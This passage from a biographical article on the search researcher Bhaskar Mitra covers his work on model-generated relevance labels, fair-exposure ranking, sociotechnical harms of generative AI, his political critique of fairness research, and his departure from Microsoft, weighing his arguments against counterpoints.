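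This objection applies less to Bing's method, because searchers' ratings determine which prompt Bing uses and trained assessors recheck a sample of the labels every week. Soboroff also allows for model judges that have human relevance data the tested systems lack. A public benchmark without fresh human labels lacks these checks, so success at Bing is not a good reason for TREC to give up its assessors. Thomas and colleagues had warned that model labels might favour rankers built on language models, though they had not yet seen any sign of overfitting to the labels.

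Mitra helped to test for such biases in *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with Clarke and others. The paper released 42 sets of labels made by language models, 33 from eight competing teams and nine from the organisers. Each set covered the same 25 queries from the 2023 Deep Learning Track, including ten written by language models. Many of the methods ranked search systems consistently, but some graded more generously than others. Such labels may therefore be safer for comparing two systems than for measuring how good either one is.

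Another of Mitra's projects had gone further by using models to write both the queries and the judgments, and the resulting collection ranked systems much as a real one did. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) examined bias in such data in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*.

### Offices and awards

Mitra has also held a series of volunteer posts, most of them connected with SIGIR. The dates come from his curriculum vitae.

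| Years | Post | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 2020 | Teacher at AFIRM, a summer school in Cape Town | Lectures and practical sessions on neural ranking for researchers in Africa |
| 2021 | Diversity, equity and inclusion chair, SIGIR conference | Making the conference more open to under-represented groups |
| 2022–2025 | SIGIR Community Relations Coordinator | Liaison between the organisation and its members |
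| 2024–2027 | Associate editor, *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* | Overseeing peer review of papers submitted to the journal |
| 2025–2028 | SIGIR Secretary | Sitting on the executive committee and recording business meetings |

The secretary is elected, and Mitra announced the result in June 2025, a month before he wrote publicly about leaving Microsoft. He has continued this work as an independent researcher. In 2026 he co-chaired the IR-for-Good track at a European conference and co-organised a SIGIR workshop on justice and democracy.

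In 2024, three years after Mitra finished his doctorate, SIGIR gave him two Early Career Researcher Awards, one for research and one for community engagement.

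## From fairness research to political critique, and leaving Microsoft

Benchmarks such as MS MARCO measure how well a ranking serves the person searching. Around 2020, Mitra also began to study how rankings affect the people whose work they list, such as writers, musicians and job applicants. He started with a mathematical account of fairness, and six years later he cited its central principle as an example of what was wrong with the field.

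### Fair exposure

Searchers look mostly at the top of a list, so the first result gets far more attention than the second, even when the two are equally good. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), Diaz, Mitra and colleagues proposed that items equally relevant to a query should get the same exposure, or share of users' attention, on average. No fixed ranking can achieve this, because one item has to come first, but a search engine can by changing the order each time somebody enters the query.

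Suppose that documents A and B are equally relevant, that everyone looks at the first result, and that half of the searchers go on to the second. If A always comes first, its exposure is 1 and B's is 0.5. If each comes first half of the time, both average 0.75. Diaz and colleagues score a system by its distance from this ideal:

error = Σ (actual exposure − ideal exposure)²

The fixed order has an error of (1 − 0.75)² + (0.5 − 0.75)² = 0.125, and the alternating order has an error of 0.

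Searchers lose nothing when a system alternates between two equally good documents. But real systems can only estimate relevance, so the more they shuffle, the more often a poor result lands near the top. The researchers therefore judged each system over a range of settings, from no shuffling to complete shuffling. A neural network trained directly for fair exposure scored 3.9% higher than the same network with standard training. TREC's organisers used expected exposure to score teams in their fairness task (*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, 2021).

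Diaz and colleagues also tested fairness between groups. Their data described web pages rather than people, so they sorted the pages into three groups by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages, and treated these as demographic groups. This was a sensible check that the method could balance groups of any kind, but it could not show whether the method would help people who face discrimination.

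### Risks to workers and to the web

After moving to Microsoft Research in 2022, Mitra wrote more about harms that a better ranking formula could not fix. In *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (2023), Gausen, Mitra and Lindley examined AI systems that search a company's internal documents and answer employees' questions. One of their examples was Microsoft's Viva Topics.

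Their framework links a broad consequence for the workforce to the mechanism that causes it and the risks to individual workers. Suppose an engineer writes a guide to fixing a fault, and the company's chatbot answers questions with a paragraph from it without naming her. The consequence is appropriation, and the mechanism is the extraction of her knowledge without credit. Her colleagues stop contacting her and she becomes easier to replace, which weakens her position in pay negotiations. The framework's other three consequences are commodification, concentration of power and marginalisation. For instance, a system that counts documents as a sign of expertise commodifies knowledge by rewarding people for writing more, regardless of quality.

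Gausen and colleagues recommend keeping authors' names attached to their text unless they object, and letting workers correct the system's description of them. They also recommend that employers pay workers for any extra work created by maintaining the system. The framework came from a review of published research and two workshops with other technology researchers and developers. Nobody observed workers using such a system, so the framework is a checklist of possible harms and cannot show how common they are.

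Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) applied the same framework to search and identified five consequences in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, a book chapter they describe as incomplete and speculative.

| Consequence | One way it could come about |
|---|---|
| Disruption of the information ecosystem | Chatbots answer from websites without sending them visitors, so the sites lose income |
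| Concentration of power | Only a few companies can afford the data and computing power |
| Marginalisation | Companies train models on artists' work without paying, then automate the artists' jobs |
| Innovation decay | Academics depend on companies for resources and study what suits those companies |
| Ecological impact | More efficient models encourage so much extra use that total energy consumption rises |

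Some of the risks concern methods that Mitra knew from Bing. Search engines learn from clicks, and people who read a chatbot's summary click less, so the results underneath may get worse. The chapter also warns about using language models to label pages as relevant, because a website owner could run a similar model and adjust a page until the model rated it highly. Mitra had co-written the 2023 paper that reported Bing's use of such labels.

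Since then, the risk he has discussed most often is persuasion. A platform that holds detailed records of a person's behaviour could use a language model to phrase each answer in the way most likely to change that person's mind. Advertisers or governments might pay for this.

The chapter proposes fairly conventional remedies, including legal penalties for propaganda, safety rules like those for food and cars, and licensing deals for the people whose work trains the models. Mitra and colleagues also suggest public computing facilities and "data strikes", in which creators withhold their work. They want researchers to have access to finished products as well as models, because a model alone does not show how people use it. Most of these measures would leave the large platforms under private ownership, which Mitra soon came to see as the main problem.

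### Emancipatory information retrieval

In *Search and Society*, Mitra (2024) argued that fairness research had left the values and business incentives behind search engines largely unchallenged. He knew of very few fairness studies that used search logs, where real harms should be visible. His industry experience suggested that companies often know the demographics of signed-in users only, and that these tend to be loyal customers who are happier than average with the results. An audit based on them may therefore miss much of the bias.

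He also objected to studies that try to give both ends of the political spectrum equal exposure. He argued that such studies assume the two sides have equal merit, an error he calls "algorithmic bothsidism", and make it seem normal for a search company to adjust public debate.

Mitra proposed reordering priorities so that the needs of society come first, those of users and publishers second, and those of the system's owner last. Women are often under-represented in image search results for occupations, and the usual remedy is to adjust the proportions. He suggested letting feminist and anti-racist scholars, activists and artists use the results page to teach the history behind the imbalance.

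*Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (Mitra, 2025) gave this programme its name. Mitra uses the term for designing and studying ways of finding information that "challenge all forms of human oppression", as part of wider collective action. One of the programme's projects is to build search engines that work well without recording what users do. This would remove a reason for mass surveillance, along with the user data on which much of his work at Bing depended. Mitra does not propose a way to replace that data or estimate how much worse the results would be without it.

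### Leaving Microsoft

Microsoft told Mitra in June 2025 that it was laying him off. In *Why I am leaving big tech…*, a post on his website dated 16 July, he announced that he would not look for another job at a large technology company or a typical Silicon Valley start-up. He wrote that he had thought about leaving for several years and that the layoff gave him the courage to decide. The magazine *Disjunctions* published an updated version of the post in its first issue. His June 2026 paper says only that he "decided to leave" in objection to the industry's harmful impact on society, and does not mention the layoff.

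Mitra traces all his reasons to a concentration of power among people who, he believes, want a "techno-fascist future". The first is Gaza. Citing a UN special committee and Amnesty International, among others, he accuses Israel of genocide, which Israel denies, and accuses large technology companies of supporting it, profiting from it and silencing employees who object. He does not single out Microsoft. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence of anyone using its cloud and AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

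His second reason is the excitement about AI. He says companies were forcing language models into every possible product, whether or not the models helped, because promises about AI raise share prices.

The third is the treatment of "Responsible AI", the industry's name for work on the social effects of its products. He writes that employees may discuss fairness as long as the company looks good, but may not criticise its wealth, its power or its military contracts. He describes no such incident from his own work. *Search and Society*, which gives his affiliation as Microsoft Research, suggests organising to "abolish Big Tech", so he could publish some strong criticism while employed there. This is compatible with his claim that the limits were tightening.

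In the same post, Mitra describes "AI safety" as Responsible AI with social justice removed. The 2024 chapter also criticizes speculation about future catastrophes for drawing attention away from people AI already harms. It dismisses some existential risks as lacking an adequate scientific basis, but does not examine the arguments for them.

Two weeks later, in *AI as politic of class exploitation*, Mitra compared generative AI to an invention that, instead of improving a horse-drawn carriage, copies its driver and makes such frequent mistakes that the driver spends the day correcting it. His *About me* page also lists an August 2025 interview with Ariella Steinhorn for *Hard Reset*, whose headline calls AI hype "the true product".

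The carriage comparison has aged badly, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Mitra also treated AI for science as a separate and more promising technology, but that distinction is harder to maintain now that general-purpose models do scientific work.

His argument about power does not depend on the models being weak. He claims that employers can cut pay merely because people expect AI to make workers more productive. If AI does make them more productive, employers have a stronger case for cutting pay, and workers whose output trains the models still lose bargaining power. However, he provides no wage data, and knowing how capable the models are would not settle whether he is right to predict that owners will keep all the gains.

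### The liberal and critical frames

In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, the June 2026 paper, Mitra divides research on search and society into two approaches.

| | Liberal frame | Critical frame |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A good system, for example a fair or transparent one | A society in which no group dominates another |
| Methods | Fair ranking, fact-checking, explanations of results | Changing institutions as well as software, refusing to build some systems, political organising |
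| Politics | Often unstated, but based on individual rights, free speech and markets | Openly feminist, anti-racist, decolonial and anti-capitalist |

Mitra places equal expected exposure, the principle from his 2020 paper, in the liberal frame. Suppose an anti-racist article and a white supremacist article are equally relevant to a search about the American civil rights movement. Under the principle, each should get an exposure of 0.75, as in the example of documents A and B, but he thinks this is plainly wrong.

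The formula could accommodate his objection if the engine gave the second article a lower target. Diaz and colleagues had noted that a different target may be better when relevance grades put some groups at a disadvantage. Mitra rejects this solution if the platform sets the lower target alone, because its owner would then decide which speech is acceptable. His disagreement with the 2020 paper is therefore about who sets the target.

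After several years in fairness research, Mitra concluded that avoiding the question of what makes a good society is "ultimately self-defeating", and that the work seems mainly to have improved the industry's image. He still credits it with bringing together the researchers who drew him into the subject. The evidence for his harsh verdict is thin. In *Search and Society*, he had said that companies might be using fairness methods without disclosing it. In the 2026 paper, he cites that discussion to support the claim that there is no evidence of use, then argues as if the research had no impact.

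Mitra makes a related complaint about alignment research, which tries to make AI models act in line with human values. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The 2024 chapter accepted that RLHF reduces some harmful output, but objected that the developer decides what counts as harmful, without democratic oversight. By 2026, Mitra was describing alignment research itself as "untethered" from the question of who has the power to choose a model's values.

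This is unfair as a description of the whole field. The chapter itself cites a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who asks how people with different moral beliefs could agree on fair principles for AI. But Mitra is right that no company has to adopt the principles such research produces. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) gives examples of outside pressure on developers. A July 2025 US executive order bars federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate concepts such as systemic racism, and a Chinese technical document tells developers to prevent output that violates "core socialist values". A technique that makes a model follow its developer's values more reliably will also help a government that can dictate those values.

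### Three difficulties

If the two civil rights articles should not get equal exposure, somebody has to decide how much each should get. Mitra wants communities to settle such questions through deliberation, paying particular attention to marginalised groups. He admits that it is hard to favour the oppressed without letting the platform's owner define who they are, and he gives no procedure for cases where communities disagree. The civil rights example is easy compared with a search about a conflict between two peoples who have both suffered persecution. The US executive order also claims to protect AI from ideological bias, so Mitra needs a rule that would exclude such an order even when the order's supporters apply the rule.

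Mitra has also changed his position on whether the field should share one set of politics. *Search and Society* rejected a "universal" ideology and called for a plurality of humanistic and emancipatory values. The 2026 paper calls for "a unified critical approach" instead of several coexisting frames. Mitra expects a debate about the good society to divide researchers from such different backgrounds, but he argues that research without stated politics still supports the existing order, and that change must come through discussion rather than instruction from above.

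That is a good reason for researchers to state their values, but it does not show that they must hold the same ones. Even Mitra's central value, freedom from domination, does not require his opposition to capitalism. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends the same ideal and thinks a regulated market can be compatible with it. It may be easier to agree on particular limits. People with very different politics could support Mitra's proposed ban on research into AI-generated advertising designed to manipulate public opinion.

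Leaving Microsoft also made Mitra much less likely to have access to search logs and live experiments, which he had complained that fairness researchers lack. According to the 2024 chapter, the field needed some "work with access to industry to change current practices". In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra and colleagues answer that technologists who depend on the industry for their jobs are unlikely to take the risks that radical change requires. They want technologists to join the people most at risk from these systems instead of trying to rescue them.

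Mitra has had some influence through professional bodies. In *ACM and Caste* (2026), he says he noticed that the Association for Computing Machinery's policy against harassment did not mention caste. He raised this with Vanessa Murdock, then chair of SIGIR's executive committee, who took it to the association, and by April 2026 the policy listed caste as a protected category. He did not need a job at a technology company to do this, though he probably would need one to change what a major search engine shows its users.

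### Putting the ideas into practice

For the IR-for-Good track at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval in Delft, Mitra and his co-chair, Maria Heuss, required all researchers proposing a new tool or method to explain how it would benefit society, what the benefit depended on and what harm it might cause. Anyone who claimed that a more efficient model would help the environment, for example, had to consider whether lower costs would increase use enough to raise total energy consumption. Papers on fairness and transparency had to meet the same requirement. The rule is a practical way to address Mitra's complaint about untested benefits, and researchers can follow it without accepting his politics.

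In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, Mitra had proposed workshops where researchers and activists would imagine different search systems, plan how to build them, and discuss funding and protection from retaliation. The SIGIR workshop he helped organise in Melbourne in July 2026 was about resisting "corporate and authoritarian capture" of information platforms, according to his listing in *Emancipatory Information Access*. Michael Ekstrand, a co-author of the 2020 paper on expected exposure, also helped organise it.

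*Information Access of the Oppressed* contains his most detailed plan for an alternative. It draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who criticised schools for treating students as containers into which teachers deposit knowledge. Mitra and colleagues see a similar relationship between technologists, who build search platforms, and users, who cannot change them. Under what they call Freirean design, technologists would leave a platform unfinished so that marginalised communities could adapt and govern it themselves.

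This goes further than the usual practice of consulting users, because the designer could no longer veto their ideas. Mitra and colleagues define users by their lack of power over a system, not skill, and point to residents of Brazilian favelas who have long adapted technology to their own needs. They also cite Bluesky, a social network whose open protocol has let independent developers add services for blogging and sharing photos.

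Search is harder to open up in this way because somebody has to pay to copy and index the web. A European project, OpenWebSearch.EU, is already working on a public alternative to the commercial search engines. Mitra and colleagues criticise its focus on European values and interests, which they say leaves out the global south. They also expect the project to attract far more funding than their own approach, and think it may build some of the technology that their platforms would need.
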